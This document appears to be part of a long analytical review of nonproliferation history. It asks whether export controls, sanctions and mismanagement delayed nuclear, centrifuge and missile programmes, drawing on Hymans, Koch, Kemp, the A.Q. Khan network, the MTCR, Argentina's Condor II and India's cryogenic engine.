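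Iraq is Hymans's main example. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein freed his best nuclear scientist from house arrest and ordered a weapon. The work went well until Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took control in the mid-1980s. Kamel made teams duplicate one another's work and change methods whenever progress stalled. When the head of the centrifuge team asked for a year to get a first machine running, Kamel gave him 45 days, and the rotor cracked on its first test. Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade without producing any of the highly enriched uranium a bomb needs. In 1997 international inspectors judged that, without interruption, Iraq might have had a bomb in 1994 at the earliest. Hymans thinks even that date was too early.

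China appears to be a counterexample to Hymans's argument. It was poor, isolated and ruled by Mao Zedong, who distrusted experts, yet it tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of its own target. The Soviet Union helped at first but withdrew its advisers in 1960, so China worked without its main supplier for the last four years. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and protected its scientists from politics. He also thinks China was lucky in its timing. In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent leading nuclear scientists to work on farms and wrecked the project to build a nuclear submarine.

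India took ten years, from 1964 to 1974, to reach its test, and Hymans attributes this pace to a civil service inherited from British rule, which let scientists lead. But by his own account, India was the only country on the list with ready access to separated bomb material when it began. Most analysts regard getting that material as the hardest step. With that head start, ten years is not especially quick, and India's example supports his argument less than he suggests.

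He also finds that prior experience does not explain the pattern, because the first three nuclear powers began with almost none, while most later projects started in countries that had run research reactors for years. Strong political will was not necessary either. France tested a bomb less than six years after its prime minister decided to build one, although several prime ministers in between tried to ignore the decision.

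A lack of money does not seem to explain the failures either. Average income per head at the start of a project, in 1990 dollars, was $5,520 for the countries that failed and $3,773 for those that succeeded.

Comparing countries by average income cannot show whether bad management or a shortage of industrial skill mattered more. Libya and Iraq had oil money, but that does not give a country toolmakers, chemical engineers or firms that can work to fine tolerances, so a shortage of industrial skill could explain much of the same pattern. South Africa, the only quick success after 1970, does not separate the two explanations either, because it had a developed industry as well as professional scientists.

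A more serious problem is that Hymans already knows the outcome when he judges how well a country managed its project, and he admits that institutional quality is hard to measure precisely. He classes Stalin's bomb project as respectful of scientists and attributes China's success to one unusual general. He cites historians for both judgements, and they may be right, but a reader who knew only that these were dictatorships with violent, interfering leaders would have predicted slow projects. The Iraqi evidence is more convincing because it shows that interference caused particular delays.

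### How much controls slowed the programmes

The political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch defends supply controls in *Frustration and Delay* (2019), arguing that they frustrated and delayed nuclear programmes. She calls these their secondary effects. Controls could cause delay because a country that cannot order a complete plant has to buy parts one at a time through middlemen, hide the purchases, accept worse substitutes or learn to make the parts itself. Each workaround takes time, even if it succeeds.

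Hymans's own account of Iraq contains evidence for this view. He writes that the project came to depend on "unreliable and exploitative foreign suppliers", and that Kamel's black-market purchases were so blatant that they attracted attention by the end of the 1980s. Hymans treats both as signs of bad management. But Iraq would have had less need of exploitative suppliers if it could have bought openly, so the controls probably caused some of the delay he attributes to Kamel.

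Koch's 2014 dissertation covers every country since 1939 and examines two decisions, starting a nuclear weapons programme and speeding one up. It uses event-history models, which estimate how a condition changes the chance that an event will happen in a given year if it has not happened yet. Having a nuclear rival and having prior experience with reactors had the largest effects on starting a programme. Governments with independent nuclear agencies were more likely to accelerate one, and those with weak civilian control over the military were less likely to.

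The result for independent agencies fits Hymans's claim that autonomous scientists do better. The support is limited, because deciding to speed up a programme does not mean it goes faster. Koch compares it to steering a heavy lorry, which takes a while to turn. Pakistan decided to speed up in 1975 and again in 1977, but produced highly enriched uranium only in 1983. In 1989 it decided to slow down, because its leaders thought they had enough to deter an attack and possibly also to reassure Washington. The length of a programme can therefore include pauses that a government chose, as well as delays caused by export controls or mismanagement.

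Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that the physicist R. Scott Kemp rejects the view that most countries must buy sensitive technology abroad to develop nuclear arms. If he is right, refusing to sell it would cause little delay.

In the list of seventeen, the averages for early and late successes differ by nearly ten years. Attributing the whole gap to controls would ignore mismanagement, weak industry and deliberate pauses. There is also little evidence about the effect of the strict NSG rules. Pakistan and South Africa had finished before the suppliers tightened them, and North Korea is the only later success that worked under the strict rules for long, roughly 17 of its 29 years. North Korea had many other handicaps, and nobody knows how long it would have taken without strict controls, so this one case cannot show how many years they add.

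### Countries that never started

Controls might also deter countries from starting a weapons programme. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) studies a related tool, economic and political sanctions by the United States. Unlike technology denial, sanctions can hurt a country that makes all its own equipment. But both make a weapons programme less attractive, and a leader deciding whether to start one would consider both.

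Miller combines a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000 with his own data on American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He dates the credible threat of sanctions to the late 1970s, when Congress wrote it into law. Since then, he finds, sanctions have not stopped programmes already under way, but the threat of them has deterred other countries from starting. Countries that depended most on the United States for trade and protection had the most to lose, so those that went ahead were "insulated, inward-looking regimes", which were the least likely to give in to sanctions.

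Hymans's dates are consistent with this. Thirteen of his seventeen projects began between 1942 and 1979, and only four, in North Korea, Iraq, Iran and Syria, began between 1980 and 2010. But other things changed too, including the spread of membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the end of the Cold War. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, gives most of the credit to a political climate that the United States created, in which many states kept the option of a bomb without building one. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, notes that most states with the technology to make bomb material have put off building weapons or decided against it.

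Petrovics (2018) is less optimistic about pressure in *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, concluding from more than 8,000 yearly observations of countries between 1945 and 2012 that the most common coercive tactics are more likely to encourage proliferation than to reverse it. This need not contradict Miller, since a threat can deter a country that has not started a weapons programme, while carrying it out makes one that has more determined. CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) adds that pressure works only if a government believes it will escape punishment by holding back.

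If Miller is right, comparing how long programmes took before and after the controls is misleading, because different kinds of countries were trying in each period. Suppose ten countries want a bomb. Five are capable industrial countries that would need 7 years, and five are badly managed countries that would need 17. If all ten try, the average is 12 years. Now suppose the United States threatens to cut off trade and military protection, and the five capable countries, which rely on both, decide not to try. The other five still take 17 years each, so the average rises by five years even though no programme has slowed.

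The error can also go the other way. Suppose export controls discourage the five weaker countries, which cannot manage without imports, and slow the five capable ones from 7 years to 10. The average for the remaining countries is then 10 years, down from 12 for all ten, which wrongly suggests that the controls made the bomb easier to build.

The historical record looks more like the case in which capable countries drop out. Many of the states best able to build a bomb were already in the NSG by the late 1970s, and the countries that Miller expects threats to deter were close American partners such as South Korea and Taiwan. Hymans's list cannot be used to test this, because it leaves out countries that only explored the bomb, including Taiwan. If controls and threats worked mainly by deterrence, their main effect was to keep projects off the list, and programme times will show little of it.

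## Uranium centrifuges: programme histories and interviews

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards, leaving a slightly higher proportion of the rare uranium-235 near the centre. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant passes it through many connected machines, called a cascade.

The wartime American plant at Oak Ridge enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion. R. Scott Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), writes that it employed some 12,000 people at its peak, had 44 acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. He adds that by the 1960s a centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. A diffusion plant was hard to build without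 a large nuclear industry and hard to hide because of its size and power use. Centrifuges largely removed both obstacles.

### The refusals of 1954 and 1960

American officials tried to deny centrifuges to others after the US had abandoned them. In 1941 US planners spent nearly four times as much on centrifuges as on diffusion (Wellerstein 2012, *Zippe's Centrifuges*). But the machines kept breaking down, and the Manhattan Project dropped them in 1944.

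Ten years later Brazil's National Research Council tried to buy three low-capacity centrifuges from a West German firm. The Western allies' occupation law still tightly limited uranium enrichment in West Germany. The State Department called the sale "contrary to U.S. interests", and an allied board voted against it on 9 November 1954, according to Burr (2015), who published the documents but found no record of the department's reasons. The occupation soon ended, and the Brazilians got their centrifuges a few years later.

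The refusal had delayed the purchase by a few years, but the three machines did Brazil little good because it could not make more of them. In 1960 Senator Albert Gore asked an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, whether Brazil was incapable of reproducing what it had bought, and the official told Congress that it was. Brazil began its own centrifuge programme only in 1979, according to Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014).

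The Soviet Union, meanwhile, had captured German and Austrian scientists in the war, and by 1953 they and their Soviet colleagues had perfected a simple, reliable centrifuge. The first Soviet plant opened in 1957, and the United States did not learn of it for 34 years. Wellerstein, summarising an earlier article by Kemp, writes that the improvements were clever but relied on engineering ideas that were mostly half a century old, so the Americans could have made the same machine during the war.

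Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist among the captured scientists, left the Soviet Union in 1956 and promoted the centrifuge in the West. He briefed American officials in early 1957 and reproduced the design at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960. The US government published his reports. Kemp explains in the Sokolski volume that the Atomic Energy Commission doubted the design's potential and found it inconvenient to classify a foreigner's work. He writes that almost all the programmes that began over the next two decades relied on those reports.

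By February 1960, AEC officials were telling colleagues from the CIA, the State Department and the White House that 20 countries could build a centrifuge plant. That summer an American team visited Bonn, The Hague and London to persuade the three governments to keep their research secret. West German diplomats worried that secrecy would make people suspect their country of running a nuclear weapons programme, which a treaty forbade, but their government agreed. The Dutch followed in early 1961, completing what officials later called a "gentlemen's agreement".

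Someone leaked the talks to a trade newsletter, and on 11 October 1960 The New York Times and The Washington Post put centrifuges on their front pages. Time's *Atoms at Retail* said that Mao, Castro or Nasser might soon have a bomb. Burr notes that the coverage made the technology's potential better known around the world.

The campaign's sponsors had modest hopes. The AEC's chairman, John McCone, thought controlling the secret might be almost impossible but was "worth trying", and he told the secretary of state that controls would hold only for a while. The controls covered only new developments, because German scientists had already published much of their work. British experts warned that anyone could use the published material to build inefficient machines that would still make bomb uranium. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch research, was more hopeful because nobody had yet released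 the practical know-how.

Kemp counts nine countries with successful programmes within a decade of the American campaign. Going by his start dates, five of these seem to be the Soviet Union, the United States and its three partners, which already had the technology or shared the secret. The other four would be Israel, France, China and Australia. According to Burr, China had received centrifuge technology from Moscow, so Western secrecy could hardly have stopped it. The agreement therefore failed to stop three or four outsiders in the 1960s, fewer than the figure of nine suggests. But China was the country that had most worried the AEC's head of classification.

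### Fifteen people, fifteen months

The AEC wanted to know how hard Zippe's machine was to copy, so it paid the Union Carbide Nuclear Company to develop a faster version and connect several machines. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), which relies on Kemp's research, reports that within 15 months a team of no more than 15 people had mastered the machine and learned to make every component and run a cascade at 80 per cent efficiency. Kemp says that a British team of similar size took about as long, and that neither team had relevant experience.

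Both teams had advantages that a country under embargo would lack. Union Carbide, an established nuclear contractor, could buy whatever it needed from American industry. The British could too, and Kemp notes that the United States deliberately passed them centrifuge technology in 1960. The test measured how quickly a few engineers could copy the machine when nobody was trying to stop them.

Union Carbide's 15 months also ended at a first demonstration. In 1960, and again in 1964 after the test, the company separately estimated how long different kinds of country would need to build a plant that could supply a weapons programme.

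| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without knowledge of American work | 1964 estimate, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate, such as Israel or Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Non-industrial, such as Cuba or Egypt | 8 years, with outside help | could not do it | 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

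Most of the estimates rose even though a small team had mastered the machine quickly. The difference between the last two columns is an early forecast of the delay secrecy would add. Union Carbide's analysts expected secrecy to delay an industrial country by three years and an intermediate one by two, and they thought a non-industrial country could not succeed without outside help. Nobody could check these forecasts against experience in 1964, and the government still withholds much of the reasoning behind them. But they suggest that denial would matter most to the countries with the least industry.

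### Urenco, Khan and his customers

Countries that bought reactor fuel from the United States had a reason to want their own centrifuges. In 1960 McCone suggested that the United States could discourage them by flooding the market with cheap fuel. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970 to develop centrifuges together, and in 1971 they founded a joint company, Urenco, to sell enrichment, according to NEI Magazine's *Tracking the technology*. In 1973 the United States briefly stopped taking orders because it feared it could not meet demand, which made self-sufficiency look more important.

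Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor. In 1975, when the gentlemen's agreement had been in force for about 14 years, he stole designs and supplier lists for Pakistan's weapons programme. Kemp estimates that around 1983 Pakistan could enrich enough uranium for one bomb every two years, and Koch dates the programme's first highly enriched uranium to the same year. 1983 was 8 years after the theft and 26 years after the first Soviet plant opened. Pakistani engineers must have enriched small amounts earlier, so the time to a first demonstration would be shorter.

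Khan then sold what Pakistan had acquired. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) places his first major deal with Iran in 1987 and a shipment of surplus Pakistani machines in 1994 and 1995. International inspectors first saw Iran's centrifuges in February 2003. Khan's dealings with North Korea are harder to date. North Koreans visited his laboratories until at least 2001, and their government denied having a centrifuge programme before revealing one.

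Libya was Khan's most ambitious customer. From 1997 it bought 220 older centrifuges, then ordered 10,000 advanced ones and a workshop to make more. In October 2003 British and American intelligence agencies had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy. Libya gave up its programme that December without having received enough parts to assemble the advanced machines. Pakistan arrested Khan in February 2004.

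### Kemp's twenty countries

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) reconstructed the centrifuge programmes of 20 countries and used this history to argue that export controls cannot stop centrifuges from spreading. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, which counts 21 programmes, he also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran.

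In his chapter for Sokolski, Kemp reports that 17 of the 20 countries began with small, simple machines that export restrictions do not effectively control, and that 14 developed centrifuges good enough for weapons without foreign assistance. (Peter Jenkins, reviewing the 2014 article for the website LobeLog, gives 13 instead of 14.) Programmes with known dates took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to get a basic machine ready for mass production. Kemp says technology was once a real barrier, but the barrier faded in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing improved. He concludes that nearly any country could now build a basic centrifuge plant if it could organise the work.

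"Without foreign assistance" needs qualifying, because by Kemp's own account almost all the new programmes started from Zippe's published reports. The study therefore mostly measures how long the task took once secrecy had failed, and gives little evidence of how long it would have taken if governments had kept those reports secret.

The average also covers only the time to a stage well short of a weapon. Australia, the slowest independent programme, took almost six years to get a cascade working with at most six people. A value that far above the average would push the spread beyond 11 months, so the average probably measures an earlier stage. Kemp estimates that after that earlier stage a few dozen workers could make enough machines for a bomb-scale plant in about a year, which implies roughly three years in all. Soviet engineers needed four years just to get from a perfected machine to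 a first plant, though theirs was an industrial plant for a superpower.

Kemp's sample consists almost entirely of countries that succeeded, because abandoned projects leave few traces. Half of the 20 were industrial powers when they began: Australia, Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, the Soviet Union, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. The evidence that poorer countries can succeed rests mainly on China, India and Brazil. These are large countries with substantial scientific establishments, so their success gives only limited support to the claim that nearly any country could do the same.

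The interviews also need some caution, because a programme's technical director has good reason to emphasise his own engineers' achievements and play down stolen drawings. Such claims would add to a director's credit, unlike Khariton's admission about the Soviet bomb, which reduced his. But the directors knew details that no foreign intelligence service had, and Kemp could check their accounts of what a simple machine requires against the declassified American and British work.

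### Whether poor machines and smuggled parts cost time

The dated cases make it possible to ask whether controls still slowed countries that had to buy in secret.

| Country | Count starts | Count ends | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | programme begins, 1960 | design ready for mass production | 15 months |
| Australia | programme begins, 1965 | working cascade | almost 6 years |
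| Pakistan | Khan's theft, 1975 | bomb-scale plant, about 1983 | about 8 years |
| Libya | programme begins, about 1987 | programme abandoned, 2003 | about 16 years |
| Iran | programme begins, about 1985 | inspectors see its centrifuges, 2003 | about 18 years |

Countries that bought from smugglers took longer than those that worked openly. However, these times are measured to different end points, and smuggled supply may not have caused the delay.

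Albright and Hinderstein write that Pakistan's industry was so weak that it could not have developed centrifuges without extensive foreign assistance, and that its weapons programme still depended on imported spare parts in 2006. Kemp thinks foreign assistance probably slowed Pakistan down. Khan's drawings were incomplete and described an advanced machine that was hard to make. Pakistani engineers had to compromise so much that their version performed worse than the simple machines independent programmes usually developed. Kemp bases this account partly on statements by the programme's former head and its chief scientist, who had reason to belittle Khan's contribution. Both accounts could be right if Pakistan needed imports because it had chosen a difficult machine.

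By Kemp's figures, a country needs two years to develop a simple machine and one to four years to build a plant, or three to six years in total. Pakistan took eight, so choosing the stolen design may have delayed it by roughly two to five years. But Union Carbide estimated in 1964 that an intermediate country would need seven to nine years and a non-industrial one about nine even with help, which would make Pakistan's eight years normal.

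Even if Pakistan did lose years, export controls were only partly responsible. They kept Pakistan from openly buying a complete plant, but they did not force Khan to choose the difficult design. Kemp acknowledges that Western governments had a more direct effect by detecting the Pakistani and Iranian programmes early enough to interfere with their purchases and delay them, but he does not estimate by how long.

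Iran's case is harder to judge. Albright and Hinderstein say that Khan's designs and sample machines let Iran skip many difficult research steps. Kemp considers the design highly problematic and believes Iran would almost certainly have succeeded alone. Iran had taken about 18 years to reach the stage that inspectors saw in 2003, far longer than the average independent programme needed to develop a machine. That pace is hard to reconcile with the claim that Khan's help saved much time, unless Iran was working slowly for other reasons.

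Libya failed despite buying machines, advanced components, training and weapon designs. Kemp attributes this to its inability to run a stable development programme, and he told MIT News that Iraq may have had the same problem. Iraq had received sound advice from experienced German engineers, which Kemp says sped up its work. Both cases support his view that organisation is now the main obstacle, as does Hymans's account of Iraqi mismanagement.

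But Kemp also told MIT News that technological barriers can make such weaknesses worse. A badly run programme suffers more from having to solve every problem itself, and Khan was offering Libya a way to avoid that by supplying a complete plant with training and continuing technical help. Albright and Hinderstein think the plant could have been producing significant amounts of uranium for bombs by the end of the 2000s if governments had not exposed the network. If they are right, controls and the interception of the ship together denied Libya the one kind of help that might have made up for its poor management.

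Controls also made illicit sellers hard to trust. In October 1990 an intermediary offered Iraq centrifuge assistance and a bomb design on Khan's behalf. Iraqi weapons officials suspected a sting operation and asked for a sample, which they later said never came. An open purchase from a legal supplier would not have raised that suspicion, but the Gulf War began three months after the offer, so it is impossible to say how much the suspicion set back Iraq's programme.

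The case that controls delay capable states for long is weak. According to Jenkins, Kemp accepts that controls make the task harder, because countries must develop machines themselves and fix faults as they arise. Nextgov reports that he also sees controls as useful against high-performance centrifuges. But that offers limited protection, because slower machines make the same material and a government can build more of them. Union Carbide's forecast of two or three years may still be the best available guess for an industrial or intermediate country, while a country that cannot run a research programme might be delayed indefinitely.

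Smuggling also exposed the buyers, because intelligence agencies were watching Khan. American analysts learned a lot about Libya's purchases from his network but little about the work inside the country. They had missed the Soviet plants and for almost two decades doubted that China had centrifuges. Kemp concludes that if governments shut down the smugglers, the next country that wants centrifuges may develop simple ones at home, and foreign intelligence may not notice until that country has a bomb.

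## Missiles: programmes the supplier cartel stopped and programmes it did not

Missile suppliers formed the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to deny rivals the best means of delivering nuclear weapons. Its members apply a strong presumption against exporting rockets that can carry 500 kilograms over a distance of 300 kilometres. Since 1987, Argentina, South Africa and several other countries have given up long-range missile programmes, while India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea have kept theirs.

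### Why a voluntary rule had force

The MTCR's founders set the range limit just above the Scud-B, which flew 280 kilometres (Bowen (1997)). About a dozen countries already had Soviet Scud missiles in 1987, and according to Karp's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, the negotiators had given up on stopping them and wrote the rules to leave them out. Above the limit, the MTCR guidelines apply the presumption of denial whatever the buyer's purpose. This includes satellite launchers, because a rocket that can put a satellite in orbit can also carry a warhead.

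The rule worked without a treaty partly because the main sellers were inside the group. Karp writes that the worst offenders in 1987 were Western European countries willing to sell large rocket engines to Iraq, so the founding governments could enforce much of the rule by restraining their own firms. Members also tell one another when they refuse a sale, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, which makes it harder for a buyer to turn quietly to another supplier. The arrangement did not always work. Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu, in Arms Control Today's *Looking Back*, points out that when Iraq declared its weapons suppliers to the UN in 2002, the missile list included nine American companies, seven British and one French.

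American law penalised sellers and buyers outside the group for forbidden sales. A 1991 US defence act cut off both parties from licensed American technology and US government contracts, as Down To Earth's *Rocket row will delay space plan* reported at the time. Washington could also offer rewards. Brazil joined the group in 1995 after winning American technical help for its space launcher, according to Karp.

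### Condor II

Argentina's air force began work on a short-range missile, the Condor-1, in 1979, with the West German firm Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm as main contractor. The security organisation NTI traces the larger Condor II to the Falklands War of 1982, when a French embargo left Argentina with only five Exocet missiles. After Argentina's defeat, the air force wanted a missile that could reach the islands from the mainland. The Condor II was to carry 500 kilograms over 1,000 kilometres, well beyond the range limit the MTCR later set.

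Iraq agreed to pay just over three-quarters of the project's cost, Egypt acted as middleman, and Argentina contributed a factory and its European suppliers. More than 150 Western European engineers and 20 firms worked on it and completed the factory by 1986, a year before the MTCR existed. By 1990 Argentina had built five prototypes but never flew one.

The project fell apart between 1988 and 1990. In 1988 US prosecutors charged Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born American resident, with conspiring to export missile materials. He later admitted illegally exporting 436 pounds of carbon fabric for rocket nozzles. Egypt's president dismissed his defence minister over the smuggling, and Egypt left the project in 1989. Iraq, short of money after its war with Iran, stopped paying the same year.

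Meanwhile a dummy test had revealed serious technical faults, and the guidance system did not work properly. NTI cites an estimate by the political scientist Dinshaw Mistry that Argentina would have needed at least $6.6 billion to continue alone. Inflation was then 40 per cent a month. In September 1989 the new president, Carlos Menem, heard in Washington that Argentina risked losing American credits if it did not stop the programme.

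In August 1990 Menem cancelled the contract with the Swiss group managing development, and by that November he had ended the programme, according to a CIA report cited by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Air force officers resisted and hid key parts, including two guidance systems. The government handed these over only in September 1993 (Los Angeles Times' *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq* (1993)). In return, Washington offered to sponsor Argentina's entry to the MTCR and allowed it to buy advanced computers and nuclear technology.

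Pressure, cost and missing technology all contributed, and their effects are hard to separate. Export controls probably mattered most for guidance, since the factory was already complete and the European firms that might have fixed the guidance system now faced restrictions. But no supplier could have replaced Iraq's money. Owen Sirrs, a historian of Egypt's missile programmes quoted by NTI, thinks the Helmy case essentially broke up the network. If he is right, an ordinary smuggling prosecution did more to stop the programme than the new agreement among suppliers.

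### Programmes that stopped and programmes that continued

The other programmes differ widely in how far they had got when the pressure came.

| Country | Start | First test | Denial or pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Egypt, Iraq (Condor II) | 1982 | none | suppliers restrained, smuggler prosecuted, US credits at risk | ended in 1990 |
| South Africa | 1980s | 1989 | US support for MTCR entry depended on giving up large rockets | ended before entry in 1995 |
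| South Korea | 1970s | 1978 | US pressure, then limits agreed on joining | held back, joined in 2001 |
| India | before 1980 | 1988 | sanctions on its space agency in 1992 | continued |
| Pakistan | 1980s | 1989 | Western suppliers closed, Chinese and North Korean ones open | continued |
| North Korea | about 1980 | 1993 (Nodong) | outside the MTCR | continued |
| Iran | before 1987 | 1998 (Shahab-3) | outside the MTCR, some foreign parts | continued |

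South Africa had to give up its satellite launcher as well as its missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*. South Korea got easier terms. Karp writes that it joined the regime only after winning assurances that it could keep missiles below the limit and build larger space rockets. Taiwan, whose rocket work had alarmed Washington by 1983, also dropped its nuclear-capable ballistic missiles. Sidhu notes that Taiwan and South Korea then developed sophisticated cruise missiles. In 2021 Washington and Seoul scrapped the last limits on the range of South Korean ballistic missiles, so the restrictions on South Korea were a long delay rather than a permanent stop.

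Among the programmes that continued, the earliest tests are weak evidence of whether controls worked, because suppliers had little time to delay them. India tested its Prithvi missile in 1988 and its longer-range Agni in 1989, and Pakistan tested the Hatf II in 1989. Engineers must have been working on all three before the MTCR was a year old. Sidhu thinks governments held some of these tests partly to defy the new regime. Later tests are better evidence. In a Carnegie Endowment report, Alexander Pikayev (2001) writes that launches by North Korea and Iran in 1998 "dramatically demonstrated the inadequacy" of the existing controls.

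The MTCR looks more successful when judged by the number of countries pursuing or testing longer-range missiles. Karp estimates that roughly a dozen countries were considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s, compared with four in 2012: Iran, North Korea, India and possibly Pakistan. *Two Treaties to Contain Missile Proliferation* (Graham and Mistry, 2006) found that over 25 countries had short-range missiles, mostly of about 300 kilometres' range, but only five outside the established nuclear powers had built and tested intermediate-range ones: Israel, India, North Korea, Iran and Pakistan. Mistry's book *Containing Missile Proliferation* names the same five among the states that tested medium-range missiles despite the regime.

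Missiles were therefore common below the limit and rare above it, as we would expect if the rule worked. But long-range missiles are also harder to build, and fewer countries want them. Graham and Mistry note that the first tests of powerful multi-stage missiles almost always failed. The limit also did not stop the technology from spreading more widely. SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that the cartel's members have found it even harder to agree on decisions since one member, Russia, invaded another, Ukraine.

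### Why the stopped programmes don't give a delay

The programmes that ended differed from those that continued in much more than their access to parts, so the two groups cannot simply be counted as the MTCR's successes and failures. Egypt received about $2 billion a year in American aid, Argentina needed credit, and South Korea and Taiwan relied on American protection. North Korea and Iran had no such ties to lose. Miller found the same pattern with nuclear sanctions, which deterred countries that depended on the United States but rarely influenced those that did not.

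Karp, who admires the MTCR, and Sidhu, who doubts it, agree that a shortage of parts was not the main reason countries gave up their missile programmes. Karp denies that Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and others stopped because their programmes were "technically unsupportable", and he credits a growing international norm against missiles. Sidhu says domestic political change and better relations with neighbours mattered at least as much as the embargo in Argentina, Brazil, Libya and South Africa. Karp's claim fits South Africa, which had already flown a large rocket, but it does not fit Argentina very well, because Argentina was struggling with guidance when it gave up Condor II.

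When a government abandons a missile programme, we also can't know when it would have succeeded. Condor II had gone eight years without a flight when it was abandoned, and counting the years since 1990 as added delay would credit the cartel with every later Argentine government's lack of interest. The comparison can show that export controls combined with American pressure worked better on countries that wanted something from Washington, but not how much of that effect came from the controls.

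Analysts widely agree that controls could slow the programmes of countries that continued, but there is little evidence of how much. Mistry (2003) concludes in *Beyond the MTCR* that the regime may temporarily weaken a state's determination to build missiles but cannot prevent it from succeeding. Iran was still importing parts such as graphite exhaust vanes as late as 2010, according to US diplomatic cables that Karp cites. The Israeli missile expert Uzi Rubin thinks such imports sped up Iran's work but did not decide whether it would succeed. The controls may also have helped some programmes. India's government justified its missile programme partly as protection against embargoes, and Sidhu argues that the MTCR revived flagging domestic support for missile work in several countries.

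States got round the cartel by trading with countries outside it. China, which never joined, sold M-11 missiles to Pakistan in 1992 and 1993. In *Proliferation Rings*, Braun and Chyba (2004) cite unnamed officials who said North Korea had planned by 1993 to supply Pakistan with its Nodong missile. Pakistan tested its version, the Ghauri, in April 1998. That year Khan's laboratory reportedly began sending centrifuge parts and blueprints to North Korea, so each country was supplying technology that Western suppliers had refused the other. Iran's Shahab-3 is also based on the Nodong. Braun and Chyba warned that such exchanges cut the time and cost of a programme and could eventually make export controls irrelevant. That has not fully happened. Karp cites a study by Joshua Pollack showing that North Korea's missile exports had fallen sharply since the early 1990s, mainly because fewer countries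 were buying.

### India's cryogenic engine

The missile-denial case with the best-documented dates concerns a cryogenic engine that India wanted for launching satellites. Such an engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, both stored at extremely low temperatures, and gets more push from each kilogram of fuel than other chemical engines. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) needed one for the top stage of its Geosynchronous Satellite Launch Vehicle (GSLV), a rocket meant to carry heavy communications satellites towards an orbit 36,000 kilometres up.

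ISRO had tested a small engine with one tonne of thrust in 1989 and drawn up a plan for a 12-tonne stage. In January 1991, to save time and reduce risk, it instead signed a contract with the Soviet agency Glavkosmos. According to a government answer in the Parliament of India's *Cryogenic Rocket Engines from Russia* (1993), Glavkosmos would deliver two finished stages by 1995 and transfer the technology for Indian firms to make more. ISRO expected to have the GSLV in five years.

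*The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (The Week, 2026) explains that the deal was far outside the MTCR's limits. The strictest category covers engines with a total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time) of 1.1 million newton-seconds or more. The Soviet engine had 7.5 tonnes of thrust, or about 73,500 newtons. A 12-minute burn would deliver about 53 million newton-seconds, nearly 50 times the threshold. The rule classified engines by total impulse, so it covered this civilian engine even though, by The Week's account, no country has fielded a missile with a cryogenic engine.

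All the MTCR partners judged the deal inconsistent with the guidelines, according to a US statement reproduced by FAS. In May 1992 the United States banned trade with ISRO and Glavkosmos for two years. Russia, which had inherited the contract, was not yet a member, but it needed American business. Washington offered it access to the commercial launch market and a part in the space station. Yuri Koptev, the head of Russia's space agency, told parliament in Moscow that American goodwill was worth about $600 million and the Indian contract $350 million (India Environment Portal, *Russia's selfish volte face*, 1993). The Week puts the contract at only $120 million, which would have made the choice easier.

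On 16 July 1993 Russia told India that it could not transfer the technology, and it formally suspended the contract that October. Russia then agreed to sell India seven finished engines, but not the know-how to make them. Some Indian scientists claimed they already had drawings of the engine, according to The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*. In July 1993, ISRO officials were optimistic about developing an engine in India (Down To Earth's *Indian officials optimistic* (1993)).

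ISRO began its own cryogenic project in April 1994, according to SP's Aviation. The GSLV first flew in 2001, with a Russian engine. An Indian-made cryogenic stage first flew in April 2010, but it failed when a fuel pump shut down. Engineers then ran about 35 ground tests and attempted another launch in August 2013, but called it off because of a fuel leak in a different stage. On 5 January 2014 the GSLV flew with an Indian cryogenic stage (ISRO, *GSLV-D5/GSAT-14*, 2014), which burned for its full 720 seconds and put a two-tonne satellite into its planned orbit.

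This success came 20 and a half years after the Russian withdrawal. The Space Review's *GSLV-D5 success* (2014) blames denial for much of the wait, but also describes the obstacles as purely technological. ISRO had trouble making special alloys and high-speed turbines, and insulating the fuel. A full technology transfer would have helped, but Indian factories would still have had to learn how to do the work.

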